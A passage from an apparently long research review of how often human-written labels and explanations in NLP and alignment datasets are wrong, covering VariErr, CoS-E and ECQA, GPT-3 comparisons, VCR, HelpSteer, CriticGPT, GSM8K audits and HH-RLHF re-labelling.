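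The paper also reports that 188 of the 500 items, or 37.6%, are "self-identified as errors". This is probably the number of items with at least one explanation that its writer did not endorse. It cannot be the number of items with a label error, because there are only 129 wrong labels. The figure for peers has the same problem, because the paper gives 258 items but only 236 labels lost their peers' support.

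*How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) provides an independent check. Of its 333 items with more than one first-round label, 117 had at least one label error. There were 129 wrong labels in total, so between 117 and 129 of the 500 items contain a label error, which is about a quarter rather than 37.6%.

None of these rates applies to ordinary data, because VariErr took its items from ChaosNLI, which collected 100 new labels per item for examples on which earlier annotators had disagreed. As Choi notes, ChaosNLI used only items whose majority label was chosen by just three of the five original annotators. Such items are prone to mistakes as well as differences of interpretation. The rates also can't be compared with the error rates for e-SNLI, because VariErr's judges decided only whether an explanation made sense for its label. VariErr is better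 suited to comparing kinds of disagreement and to testing automatic error detectors. Later work such as *EVADE* (2025) uses it for such tests.

### Difficult items or different annotators?

If most disagreement comes from difficult items, a dataset's makers could clarify the instructions or drop those items. If it comes from lasting differences between people, a single correct label may not exist. Chew and colleagues tried to separate these sources with a model adapted from survey research and psychological testing:

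*Y*ᵢⱼₜ = *μ*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ + *ρ*ᵢ + *σ*ᵢⱼₜ

Here *Y*ᵢⱼₜ is the response of annotator *i* to item *j* on occasion *t*, and *μ*ⱼ is the item's true label. The other terms are the item's difficulty (*β*), the annotator's general tendencies (*ρ*), and momentary lapses, such as those from fatigue (*σ*). Because labels are not numbers, in practice the sum sets the odds that the annotator answers correctly. To allow for label variation, the researchers replace *μ*ⱼ with *μ*ⱼ + *δ*ᵢⱼ, where *δ*ᵢⱼ is the annotator's own stable reading of the item.

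They fitted three statistical models to VariErr, each with a different definition of failure. The table shows how much the odds of failure varied with each factor, as a standard deviation on a logarithmic scale. A value of 0 means the factor made no difference.

| Definition of failure | Item | Writer | Judge | Writer-judge pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The annotation departs from the consensus | 0.74 | 0.30 | – | – |
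| The writer rejects their own explanation | 0.05 | 1.19 | same person | – |
| A judge rejects the explanation | 0.97 | 0.13 | 1.08 | 0.48 |

The second row shows that the number of their own explanations writers rejected depended almost entirely on the writer and hardly at all on the item. A writer one standard deviation above the average would reject about 21% of their own explanations, and a writer one standard deviation below it about 2%.

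The third row shows that who wrote an explanation makes little difference once the model accounts for who is judging it. The writers who took back many explanations were therefore probably strict judges rather than poor writers. The 11.4% figure depends on how strict four particular people were, so it could change with different judges.

Chew and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that VariErr fits individual truths better than a single shared truth. Under their test, a dataset of individual truths should show far more variance from writers and writer-judge pairs than from items. The variances (the squares of the figures in the table's last row) are 0.02 for writers, 0.23 for pairs and 0.94 for items. Only the variance for judges, 1.16, is larger than that for items, and judges can differ in strictness without reading the sentences differently. The pairs also include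 annotators judging their own work, so some of the pair variance may come from people favouring their own explanations.

Their finding about ambiguity has a similar weakness. Annotations of ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of departing from the consensus. But an item counted as ambiguous if judges had accepted more than one label for it, and when annotators choose different labels, some must depart from any single consensus.

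The model also cannot measure momentary lapses in VariErr, because nobody labelled an item twice. The researchers instead scored each annotation in two ways and treated the scores as if they came from two labelling occasions. The first score counts any departure from the consensus label as an error. The second also considers the explanation and does not count a wrong label with a bad explanation as an error. Under the second score, the "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper" annotation would be correct.

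The evidence that the four annotators had stable habits is stronger. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to identify which annotator had produced a label and explanation. The best classifier was right 56.5% of the time for a single annotation, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy reached 96.4% when they averaged 50 annotations by the same person. But the consistent differences between annotators include sentence length and a fondness for words like "might", so they do not show that each person's reading was defensible.

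### Correction or persuasion?

VariErr counts an explanation as an error when its writer takes it back. But the writers saw their peers' arguments at the same time as their own, so a peer may have persuaded a writer to move from one defensible reading to another. In that case, VariErr would label a defensible reading as an error.

An item from the paper's appendix looks like such a case. The premise is that students of human misery can savor its sadness, and the hypothesis is that they will be delighted to see how sad it is. One annotator chose neutral because it was unclear whether the students would be delighted. Another chose entailment, reasoning that "savor" implies delight. In the second round, the first annotator rejected both neutral explanations, including their own, and accepted the one for entailment. The other two annotators still found the neutral explanations sensible. The disagreement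 came from two ways of understanding "savor", not from an overlooked detail like the price in the newspaper example. Neutral would still have been marked as an error if another annotator had not also chosen it and stood by it.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues hid the annotators' names to reduce group pressure, and they let each judge decide independently instead of asking the group to agree on a label. However, a judge could still see, for example, that two people had argued for neutral and only one for contradiction. *On Human Label Variation and Explanations in Natural Language Inference* (Peng, 2025), a talk by one of VariErr's creators, compares the second round with adjudication, the usual process in which annotators discuss their disagreements. By convention, a label that someone changes during adjudication counts as a corrected error. The rule therefore follows normal practice, but adjudication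 is open to the same objection.

Explanations can change people's minds. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), a study of news classification, participants changed 19.89% of their decisions after reading detailed explanations from an AI system, compared with 7.53% after brief ones. Some participants initially agreed with the reference label, then switched to a different one. A single sentence from a fellow annotator could have quite a different effect.

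People also change their labels when nobody argues with them. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), a person labelled the same news texts twice without seeing the earlier labels. The two rounds had an agreement score of about 0.80, where 1 is perfect. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had an expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label them, then repeat the task months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but changed labels in every myth. Some of VariErr's 221 cases are probably inconsistency of this kind, where the annotator was neither persuaded by anyone nor had found a mistake.

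The peers' verdicts give a rough idea of how much the objection matters. For entailment and contradiction, peers also rejected most of the explanations that writers took back, which suggests that those explanations had real faults. For neutral, however, the paper's counts imply that peers rejected only 26 of the 61 explanations that writers took back. At least two of the three peers approved of each of the other 35, so many of those look more like changes of mind than errors. A firmer answer would need a comparison group of writers who reread their own explanations without seeing anyone else's, which VariErr lacks.

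## Why were explanations for commonsense questions so poor, and what improved them?

In CoS-E, a dataset of explanations for multiple-choice questions about everyday life, 529 questions have the same explanation, "rivers flow trough valleys", with that spelling. Wiegreffe and Marasović also found "health complications" 134 times and variants of "this word is the most relevant" 522 times. These make up about 11% of the 10,962 explanations in version 1.11. They are obvious errors, unlike the disputed readings in VariErr. The most likely cause is that some workers pasted in filler and the project's checks didn't catch it. When another team collected new explanations for the same questions with stricter instructions, most of the new ones gave a real reason.

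### How filler got into CoS-E

*Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoS-E, a dataset of human-written explanations for questions from CommonsenseQA. Each question had three answer options in version 1.0 and five in version 1.11. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw the question, the options and the correct answer. They highlighted the relevant words in the question and briefly explained why the answer was the most appropriate. Only one worker explained each question.

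The web form required at least one highlighted word and an explanation of at least four words. It also rejected text that only copied part of the question or an answer option. Afterwards, the researchers deleted explanations that followed a template, such as "[answer] is the only option that is obvious", and had workers write new ones.

"Rivers flow trough valleys" passes all these checks because it has four words and copies nothing from a typical question. "Health complications" has only two words, and "Carpets in Chennai", the explanation for a question about what could go on top of wood, has three. Either the length check did not apply to all of version 1.11 or workers found a way around it.

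Wiegreffe and Marasović think one worker was probably responsible for the sentence about rivers, and Sun and colleagues suspect it served as a default placeholder. Other explanations look like text copied from search results. Narang and colleagues quote a question about what a girl who disapproved of kissing boys thought they had. The answer is "cooties", and the explanation is "american horror comedy film directed". The explanation for another question, about children who did not clean up after playing with toys, is "Diana play with New Toy Bus", which sounds like the title of an online video.

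Rajani and colleagues conceded that many explanations were still noisy after the checks, but considered them good enough for training a language model. When workers saw the answer options and explanations for 400 examples, but not the questions, they picked the recorded answer only 52% of the time.

Narang and colleagues had raters judge 100 CoS-E explanations, using the same procedure as for e-SNLI. A majority of raters thought the explanation supported the answer in only 16 cases. That is an error rate of 84% (interval 75.6% to 89.9%), compared with 22% for e-SNLI.

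Some workers may have had to defend answers they did not believe, but this can explain only some of the faulty explanations. When Narang and colleagues answered a set of the questions themselves, they chose the recorded answer 80.4% of the time, so they disagreed with about a fifth of the answers. More than four-fifths of the explanations had faults.

CoS-E's explanations also make poor references for scoring other explanations. Narang and colleagues wrote their own explanations and compared them with CoS-E's using BLEU, which measures shared word sequences. Theirs scored 0.51 out of 100.

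### Sorting 1,221 explanations by hand

Despite these criticisms, researchers continued to use CoS-E, so Sun and colleagues examined its faults in detail. One of them read all 1,221 explanations in the development set, the data reserved for checking models during development. The researcher checked whether each explanation added background knowledge that helps someone understand the answer, and whether it leaked the answer.

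| Class | Explanations | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds knowledge, no leak | 59 | 4.83% | "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it" (why a basketball with a hole would not be full of air) |
| Adds knowledge, leaks the answer | 82 | 6.72% | The explanation about Mexico's coffee production |
| Adds no knowledge, no leak | 533 | 43.65% | "This word is most relevant" (why a person would like a large house) |
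| Adds no knowledge, leaks the answer | 547 | 44.80% | "discount shop retail shop" (where to find a cheap book) |

The last two classes contain 1,080 explanations, so 88.45% of the explanations in the development set add no background knowledge. The numbers here come from the paper's results tables because the summary figures in its abstract and introduction disagree with each other.

Three co-authors independently sorted 100 of the explanations to check the classification. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.84 on leakage but only 0.65 on background knowledge, which makes sense because judging whether an explanation adds anything useful is usually harder than seeing whether it names the answer. Crowdworkers who sorted the same 100 agreed with the researchers on 92.

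The 88.45% figure measures how many explanations lack a reason, not how many are false. "Discount shop retail shop" is hardly a statement at all, and an explanation can add background knowledge that is untrue. In terms of the seven faults, the third class includes both irrelevant and vacuous explanations, while the fourth is mostly vacuous ones that repeat the answer.

The development set may be slightly worse than the rest of CoS-E. The sentence about rivers appears in 119 of its explanations (9.7%) and was valid for only one of those questions. If the total of 529 covers the whole dataset, the sentence appears in only about 4% of the training explanations. This difference has little effect on the overall result, since about 87% of the other development explanations also add no knowledge.

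### ECQA: new explanations for the same questions

Aggarwal and colleagues released ECQA in 2021 to fix these problems. It covers the same questions and answers as CoS-E 1.11, but it gave annotators much more demanding instructions. They had to write comprehensive explanations without redundancy, including why the correct option was right and why each of the others was wrong.

One question asks where adults use glue sticks, and the answer is "office". The CoS-E explanation is "offices employ only Adults." The ECQA explanation is more informative because it describes what a glue stick is, what adults in offices use it for, and why the other options are wrong. But it also includes the claim that "Adults don't go to classroom and school", which is false because teachers do.

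Sun and colleagues first showed raters the CoS-E and ECQA explanations for 120 questions side by side and asked which of them added background knowledge and whether each leaked the answer. In a second study, which used 100 questions, raters tried to guess the answer from only an explanation and the answer options. For a third, also with 100 questions, the researchers wrote deliberately vacuous explanations by turning each question and its answer into a statement. For ECQA, they added a sentence ruling out the other options in the same way. Raters then chose which explanation they would give to someone who lacked the necessary knowledge, such as a child. In all three studies, the result was the majority verdict of three raters.

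| Test | CoS-E | ECQA |
|---|---|---|
| Adds background knowledge | 30.0% | 85.8% |
| Leaks the answer, according to raters | 43.3% | 83.3% |
| Raters guess the answer from the explanation | 43.0% | 78.0% |
| Raters prefer it to the vacuous version | 3.0% | 73.0% |

In the third study, raters rejected both the CoS-E explanation and the vacuous one for 92 of the 100 questions. For ECQA, they preferred the vacuous one 9 times, rejected both 14 times and found both acceptable 4 times. So 27% of the ECQA explanations (interval 19.3% to 36.4%) did no better than a restatement of the question and answer. None of these tests measured how many ECQA explanations contain false claims like the one about adults and schools.

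The gap between 30.0% and 85.8% probably exaggerates ECQA's advantage, because raters seem to have judged each explanation partly by the one next to it. Sun and colleagues later repeated the first study on the same 120 questions, but showed each human explanation beside one from T5, a Google language model that they had trained on the same dataset. Raters judged that 45.8% of the CoS-E explanations added knowledge, compared with about 62.5% for ECQA, counting cases where they chose either the human explanation or both. ECQA was still ahead, but by about 17 percentage points instead of 56. Differences between raters may also explain some of the change, since agreement was only moderate.

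ECQA has higher leakage because its instructions ask writers to defend one option and reject four others, so they usually name the options. As with the coffee example, this doesn't matter to a human reader. But Sun and colleagues found that every ECQA explanation begins with the correct option, and their training experiments confirmed that a model given the explanation as input can learn to choose the option that comes first. They recommend shuffling the sentences before training, which removes the clue but can leave words like "these" far from what they refer to.

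### Crowdworkers against GPT-3

Another way to improve a dataset is to have a language model write the explanations. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this with a summer 2021 version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They gave it 8 to 24 examples with explanations, then a new example with its correct answer, and asked it to write an explanation. For each dataset, raters compared GPT-3's explanations with the crowdworkers' on 250 examples, with three people judging each pair.

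The researchers ran the comparison twice, first with explanations from the dataset in GPT-3's prompt, then with better ones they wrote themselves.

| Dataset | Source of explanations in the prompt | Prefer crowdworker | Tie | Prefer GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | Dataset | 20.3% | 34.9% | 44.8% |
| CoS-E | Researchers | 7.2% | 13.9% | 78.9% |
| ECQA | Dataset | 52.7% | 12.9% | 34.4% |
| ECQA | Researchers | 44.5% | 9.7% | 45.7% |
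| e-SNLI | Dataset | 63.6% | 11.6% | 24.8% |
| e-SNLI | Researchers | 49.6% | 9.7% | 40.7% |

GPT-3 sometimes reproduced the sentence about rivers when its prompt contained CoS-E explanations. When its prompts instead drew on only 115 carefully written explanations, raters judged its explanations clearly better than the crowdworkers' on CoS-E and about as good on ECQA. However, the raters often disagreed with each other, with agreement scores between 0.2 and 0.5.

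When raters scored explanations one at a time, they found GPT-3's more acceptable overall than ECQA's. But they scored ECQA's higher for supporting the answer and for adding new information (an average of 0.6 for new information, compared with 0.1 for GPT-3's). Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that these results conflict because raters were not asked to consider how well an explanation ruled out the wrong options, so ECQA's discussion of those options may have looked like unnecessary detail. *REV* found a similar trade-off in CoS-E, where model-written explanations generally supported the answer but added little new information.

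GPT-3 is now several generations out of date, and nobody seems to have published a similar test of CoS-E or ECQA with current models. The closest recent comparison is in *Multimodal UNcommonsense* (2026), which uses images with unexpected outcomes and explanations of how each outcome could have happened. *Multimodal UNcommonsense* scores the explanations from 1 to 5 for how specific they are. Those written by people averaged 2.29, and those written by a language model averaged 3.46. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, revised the human explanations, their average rose to 3.63, and the share scoring 1 or 2 fell from about 71% to 11%.

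An earlier project on unlikely situations, *UNcommonsense Reasoning* (2023), also used a language model to improve crowdworkers' explanations, producing 41,375 revised explanations. Such revision aims to keep the variety of human ideas while making the reasoning clearer. For NLI, *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024) found that human explanations varied more than those from Llama, Meta's family of language models.

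An explanation can be specific, or preferred by raters, and still be wrong. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible answers to commonsense questions were. The ratings shifted when people read a language model's argument for or against an answer. Raters may therefore prefer a fluent explanation partly because it has persuaded them that a doubtful answer is right.

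### Which collection rules go with better explanations?

CoS-E's rules look weak compared with those of VCR, a dataset of questions about film scenes. *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018) describes how VCR's crowdworkers looked at a still image and wrote a question, its answer and an explanation. They produced about 290,000 such sets. The table is based on Wiegreffe and Marasović's overview of how the three projects controlled quality.

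| | CoS-E | e-SNLI | VCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the answer | Someone else | Someone else | The worker who explained it |
| Entry test | None listed | None listed | An exam that included writing a question, answer and explanation |
| Guidance on content | Base the explanation on the highlighted words | Make it self-contained, and follow separate rules for each label | Follow examples of good explanations |
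| Minimum length | 4 words | 3 words or word-pieces | 5 words |
| People reviewing work during collection | None listed | None listed | The lead researcher every 48 hours, and trusted workers who rated about 1 task in 50 |

VCR's organisers also removed workers who received low ratings. Its explanations average 16 words, and almost every one is unique. VCR's error rate, 12.1% in *e-ViL*, is lower than those of CoS-E and e-SNLI, but Narang and colleagues used a different question and scoring for those two.

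Other evidence for VCR's quality is weaker than it looks. People picked the right explanation out of four in 93% of cases, but the three wrong ones were originally written for other questions. People could therefore pick a poor explanation because it was the only one written for that question.

The minimum length required of explanations probably matters little, since e-SNLI had the lowest minimum but far better explanations than CoS-E. Close human review may help, but e-SNLI reached its error rate without any listed review during collection. Detailed guidance on what an explanation should contain is what e-SNLI, VCR and ECQA shared and CoS-E lacked.

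e-SNLI's rule that an explanation must use at least half of the highlighted words would have been especially useful, since CoS-E's form only checked that workers had highlighted something. Enforcing the rule would have rejected the sentence about rivers for nearly every question.

These comparisons cannot show which rule made the difference, because the projects differed in many other ways. An NLI pair already contains most of the material for an explanation, while explaining the answer to a commonsense question often requires an outside fact. VCR workers wrote their own questions, so they could choose ones they knew how to explain. The project also paid well, which may have attracted more careful workers.

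CoS-E and ECQA explain the same questions and recorded answers, so comparing them comes closest to a controlled experiment. The comparison shows that the questions were not the main obstacle. But the instructions, the writers and the length of the explanations all changed at once. To separate their effects, researchers would have to randomly assign workers to different rules for the same questions, which none of these projects did.

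### Are template-like explanations faulty?

The CoS-E and e-SNLI teams both treated template-like explanations as uninformative. To find them in e-SNLI, Camburu and colleagues searched for explanations that differed from one of 56 templates by fewer than ten single-character edits.

Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that even after the rewriting, e-SNLI explanations largely followed 28 other templates, such as "X is another form of Y" for entailment, but they object that not all such explanations are uninformative. Camburu and colleagues themselves later called this reliance on templates a natural consequence of the task.

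Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend a pilot study before collecting explanations, to see how people naturally explain the task. If good explanations share a structure, they recommend using it in the instructions. They also advise dataset makers to document any common templates, because these can affect how models trained on the data behave.

The objection is sound, but it does not apply to every template. "A violin is an instrument" fits a common pattern but gives a reason. "[Answer] is the only option that is correct" would fit any question equally well, so it cannot explain any of them. A templated sentence explains an answer only if the words that fill the template add a reason, and a search for similar wording cannot determine that.

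Such a search can miss empty explanations or remove informative ones. In CoS-E, the filter missed the 522 variants of "this word is the most relevant", which are as empty as the explanations it removed. Another CoS-E question asks which involves talking: a confession, a carnival or a state park. The worker wrote "confession is the only vocal action". A stricter filter might have removed this explanation because it closely resembles the template that Rajani and colleagues deleted, even though it gives a reason, since talking is vocal.

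## What is known about errors in explanations written for alignment?

Nobody appears to have published an error rate for the written reasons in the large preference datasets. Their makers check whether annotators agree on which response is better, but annotators can agree and still give false reasons. The closest evidence comes from re-checks of school maths problems and from critiques of computer code, in which paid reviewers missed many faults but invented fewer than language models did.

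Alignment data are examples meant to teach a model to behave as people want. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the chatbot to write responses that the reward model scores highly. In some projects, annotators also justify their choices, criticise responses, or suggest improvements.

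### Reasons for preferring one response

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released what they believe was the first open, general-purpose preference dataset with human-written explanations. Three to five annotators scored each pair of responses from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. They explained their choice in a text box.

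In one example from the annotators' guidelines, the prompt asks for four actions that increase the emission of oxygen, listed with lower-case letters. The second response uses capitals and recommends exercise because it speeds up respiration. The sample explanation prefers the first response because the second ignores the lower-case rule and gets respiration wrong. To verify this, a checker has to read both responses and know that respiration consumes oxygen. An annotator could also have preferred the right response for a false reason, such as that the second response is wrong to recommend planting trees (an invented example).

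The project's filters would not catch that mistake, because they compare scores. For each pair, the researchers kept the three most similar scores and dropped the pair if these were more than two points apart. They rounded the average of the three scores to a whole number and did not train on pairs with a result of 0. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.489 to 0.878, measured with a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. Some of that rise was inevitable, since the filters removed the disagreements.

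The filters prevent one kind of label contradiction. There is no score of 0, so two scores within two points of each other can favour different responses only if they are −1 and 1. Any mix of those scores averages to 0 after rounding, so the filters exclude the pair from training as a tie. In every remaining pair, the annotators whose scores were kept therefore prefer the same response, and an explanation can contradict the label only if it contradicts the score its writer gave. The full release also includes the roughly 2,000 tied pairs, where annotators argued for different responses. Many of those disagreements may be label variation rather than error.

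Wang and colleagues also found that 7.6% of the explanations in HelpSteer2-Preference never stated which response was better. Some listed strengths and weaknesses without comparing them, and others called the responses equal although the scoring did not allow ties. The researchers dropped all of these explanations, about 2,000, because asking a language model to repair them might have introduced false statements. A missing verdict is a fault of format, so the 7.6% figure is not an estimate of how many explanations are wrong.

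A language model sorted the remaining explanations by topic and classified 61.4% as discussing correctness. Most of the explanations therefore probably make at least one claim that a fact-checker could test, but the published checks do not test these claims.

The underlying project had stricter quality control than most NLI datasets. According to *HelpSteer2* (2024), at least two people reviewed each annotation, and the vendor and researchers together excluded about half of all annotations. The excluded half probably included some sound annotations, because the vendor removed the work of annotators it did not trust, so the exclusion rate is not an error rate.

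*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor dataset, which is more than four times as large. It has 40,476 pairs, and annotators were asked for explanations of 10 to 50 words. Those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed experience as software engineers. Annotators could search the internet but not use language models. Agreement after filtering was 0.890, but this figure again covers only the scores, not the explanations.

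### Feedback for someone else to act on

For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected written feedback on 81,642 responses. Each piece of feedback is two to ten sentences long and begins with a statement of how helpful the response is, from "not" to "perfectly". Separate annotators then used the feedback to edit some of the responses, which put it to a practical test.

The researchers read early samples and concluded that outliers "tend to be mistaken", though they give no count. In their example, one annotator finds a response slightly helpful and four others find it perfectly helpful. They kept the three pieces of feedback whose verdicts agreed most. This probably removes careless work, but it could also remove the feedback of an annotator who was the only one to notice a subtle error.

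The editing stage could have measured how often feedback was wrong, but it was set up for a different purpose. At first, editors often ignored the feedback and changed what they thought needed changing. These edits shortened responses by 122 characters on average, and the researchers suspect that editors found deleting easier than writing. The team had many of these edits redone. For the final data, a language model compared each editor's summary of changes with the feedback, and the team discarded feedback that the summary did not address. An editor may ignore a comment because it is wrong or because acting on it is too much work, and the data do not show which. Giving editors a box to mark feedback as mistaken would have recorded the difference with little extra work.

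Some feedback datasets are small enough for a few bad comments to matter. In 2022, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues used only 100 pieces of human feedback to fine-tune GPT-3 to write better summaries, so each mistaken piece would have been 1% of the data.

### Critiques that miss faults

A critique explains what is wrong with a response. Critiques can err by describing faults that do not exist or by omitting real ones. Most of the evidence on human critiques concerns omissions.

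Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, collected tens of thousands of human-written critiques, mainly of summaries. One critique pointed out that a story summarized as taking place in a medieval kingdom was set in a video game. People who were shown a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. If those extra flaws were real, people working alone found only about two-thirds of what people found with help.

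For the project, people also judged whether critiques were valid and helpful, which is similar to the judgment needed to estimate an error rate. But for the training data, they judged critiques written by models. The human critiques served as examples for the model to imitate.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tested human critiques more directly. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each bug as if they had found it in review. Other contractors then reviewed the code without knowing about the bugs. These reviewers came from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data, reported a median of five years' Python experience, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique.

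The human reviewers still missed many of the inserted bugs. Both ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques, caught substantially more. McAleese and colleagues give three reasons, in order of importance: the reviewers wrote fewer comments, they sometimes didn't know a particular software library, and some bugs were very hard to spot.

However, the human critiques contained far fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than those of either model. The contractors therefore had higher precision but lower recall than the models. The two are linked, because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include both the real bug and a false alarm. The models are now more than two years old, so the size of the gap is out of date, but human reviewers probably still have the same weaknesses.

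The inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to find than the mistakes that models make naturally. Contractors were supposed to use only bugs that a model critic missed at least once in three attempts. The share of bugs that reviewers missed therefore does not apply to ordinary code. Raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs, but only 63% of the time for natural errors.

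Unlike most people who write explanations, the writers who described the inserted bugs knew what was wrong with the code. False descriptions are therefore unlikely, although a writer could still describe a bug badly or overlook another one. When contractors rated their own descriptions alongside model critiques, they typically scored their descriptions higher than independent raters did. Error estimates may therefore be too low for datasets whose writers check their own work.

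The same study gives a reason to worry about filters that discard outliers. CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training examples that a first annotator had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person rechecked the response using the critique, and in 24% of these cases confirmed a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When second annotators re-rated "flawless" responses without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings 6% of the time.

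The 24% covers only responses in which the model had already reported a problem, so the gap does not measure how much the critiques helped. Some contractors may also have accepted a false complaint. Even so, an explanation that praises a response as error-free can be wrong without anyone disagreeing with it.

### Worked solutions and offensive posts

Worked solutions are easier to check than preferences because they end in an answer. GSM8K, which Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2021, contains about 8,500 school maths problems with human-written, step-by-step solutions. Other workers solved the problems again, and the team fixed or discarded those with conflicting answers. When workers then checked a smaller subset, they still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems, which the team took as its estimate of how many contain serious errors or ambiguities.

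A later audit, by Joshua Vendrow and colleagues in 2025, found more errors. They inspected the test problems on which leading models disagreed with the recorded answer. Of the 1,319 test problems, they removed 110 (8.3%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and corrected the answers to 10 (0.8%). They would have missed any error that all the models reproduced.

Both checks cover questions and final answers, not the steps in between. Suppose two pens cost $2 each, and a solution adds the number of pens to the price (2 + 2 = 4) instead of multiplying them. The total of $4 is right, so a check of final answers would pass this solution. Neither 1.7% nor 0.8% is therefore an error rate for the explanations.

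Statements about why a post is offensive should be judged by whether they match what the post implies. For Social Bias Frames, a dataset from 2020, Maarten Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers to write the stereotype that a social media post implies. If a joke implies that women drive badly, "women are bad drivers" is a correct explanation, although the statement itself is false. An automatic fact-checker would flag it, and would pass a true statement that had nothing to do with the post. Sap and colleagues measured how often workers agreed with one another, which does not show what share of the statements misread a post.

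Some alignment datasets include reasons in the responses that a model learns to imitate. For *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026), seven experts prepared 2,782 responses grounded in Islamic ethics, theology and law, with enough reasoning to make the conclusions understandable. Each team reviewed its own work, and team leaders reviewed one another's. A language model then rated the responses for qualities such as clarity and completeness. The three teams averaged 4.90, 3.91 and 3.87 out of 5, but these ratings did not measure whether the reasoning was faithful to the tradition. The experts had adopted 19.5% of the responses word for word from language models, so the dataset is not entirely human-written.

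### Wrong answers in HH-RLHF

The most striking error rate for alignment data concerns chosen responses rather than explanations. HH-RLHF, which the AI company Anthropic released in 2022, has more than 160,000 pairs of model responses and records which one a person chose, but not why. For *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to pick out the questions about mathematics and drew 50 of them at random. Three annotators checked the chosen answers and found that more than 40% were wrong.

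If 21 of the 50 were wrong, the smallest count above 40%, the 95% interval for the error rate is 29.4% to 55.8%. This range applies only to the maths questions that GPT-4o selected, not to HH-RLHF as a whole, because early chatbots were weak at maths and most of the dataset is about other things.

A wrong answer in the chosen response also does not always mean the label is wrong. For the square root of 9, the chosen response suggests 3.16 and the rejected one gives 3, so the label is wrong. For the equation 23*z* + 3 = 10, the chosen response gives 0.7 and the rejected one gives 2.6. Both are wrong, since the correct value is 7/23, or about 0.30, but the annotator picked the closer one. The chosen response includes a worked solution with a false step, in which subtracting 3 turns 23*z* into 20*z*. A model wrote that solution, so it is not evidence of how often people write bad ones.

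Góral and colleagues suspect that annotators follow instructions to choose an option even when none is right. They gave 50 people an arithmetic quiz that included three questions with only wrong options. Participants could type any answer, but 14 failed to spot any of the three. An annotator who also has to justify such a choice must find a reason to prefer one wrong answer to another.

A second check of HH-RLHF covered ordinary conversations. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) had three members of their lab re-label 160 pairs of responses, half from the helpfulness part of the dataset and half from the harmlessness part. Unlike the original annotators, they could answer that both responses were good or both were bad. By majority vote, the response that the original annotators rejected was better in 25% of pairs (interval 18.9%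 to 32.2%), and both were bad in another 25%. The three lab members agreed moderately (kappa 0.46), so a different group might have given somewhat different figures.

The researchers then used the three annotators' notes to look for the causes of unreliable labels. The table gives the share of each cause in two groups of examples.

| Cause | Annotators disagreed | Both responses bad |
|---|---|---|
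| Clear mistake by the original annotator | 2% | 0% |
| Subjective question or missing context | 28% | 0% |
| Different criteria, such as a quick answer or a precise one | 29% | 25% |
| Same criteria, but different thresholds | 37% | 0% |
| Harmful suggestions in both responses | 0% | 39% |
| False or irrelevant content in both responses | 4% | 36% |

Clear mistakes look rare here, but the table leaves out the pairs in which the lab members preferred the rejected response, where such mistakes should be most common. Yeh and colleagues also counted a blank note as a sign of a clear mistake, because their annotators usually wrote nothing when the mistake seemed obvious, but a blank note is weak evidence that someone else was wrong.

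Even their main example of a clear mistake is debatable. A user says that board games are a great idea for a date and asks whether there are "any others". The rejected response suggests dancing and cooking, while the chosen one offers to design a custom board game. The researchers take the question to be about other activities, but the user could have meant other board games.

The causes in the table suggest where annotators would make mistakes if they had to explain their choices. In one pair, for example, both responses help a user plan a burglary. An explanation that the chosen response is more detailed could be true and still teach a model to value the wrong thing.

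### Ratings without a preference behind them

An explanation can also be accurate but have little to do with why the annotator gave a rating. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some ratings in alignment data express no real preference. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, which people give because someone asked, not because they hold an opinion.

Their evidence comes partly from PRISM, a dataset in which some people rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. In 44 cases, the same person's ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 conflicts as non-attitudes and another 14 as preferences that people had constructed on the spot. In one of those 14, a person gave two different ratings to a neutral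 answer about whether the rapper Kanye is a good role model. The answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

The researchers started from ratings that disagreed, so the 25 cases make up 57% of the conflicts, not of all ratings. They classified a conflict as a non-attitude when the text gave no plausible basis for a preference, so their finding that all the conflicts over generic content were non-attitudes follows largely from the definition.

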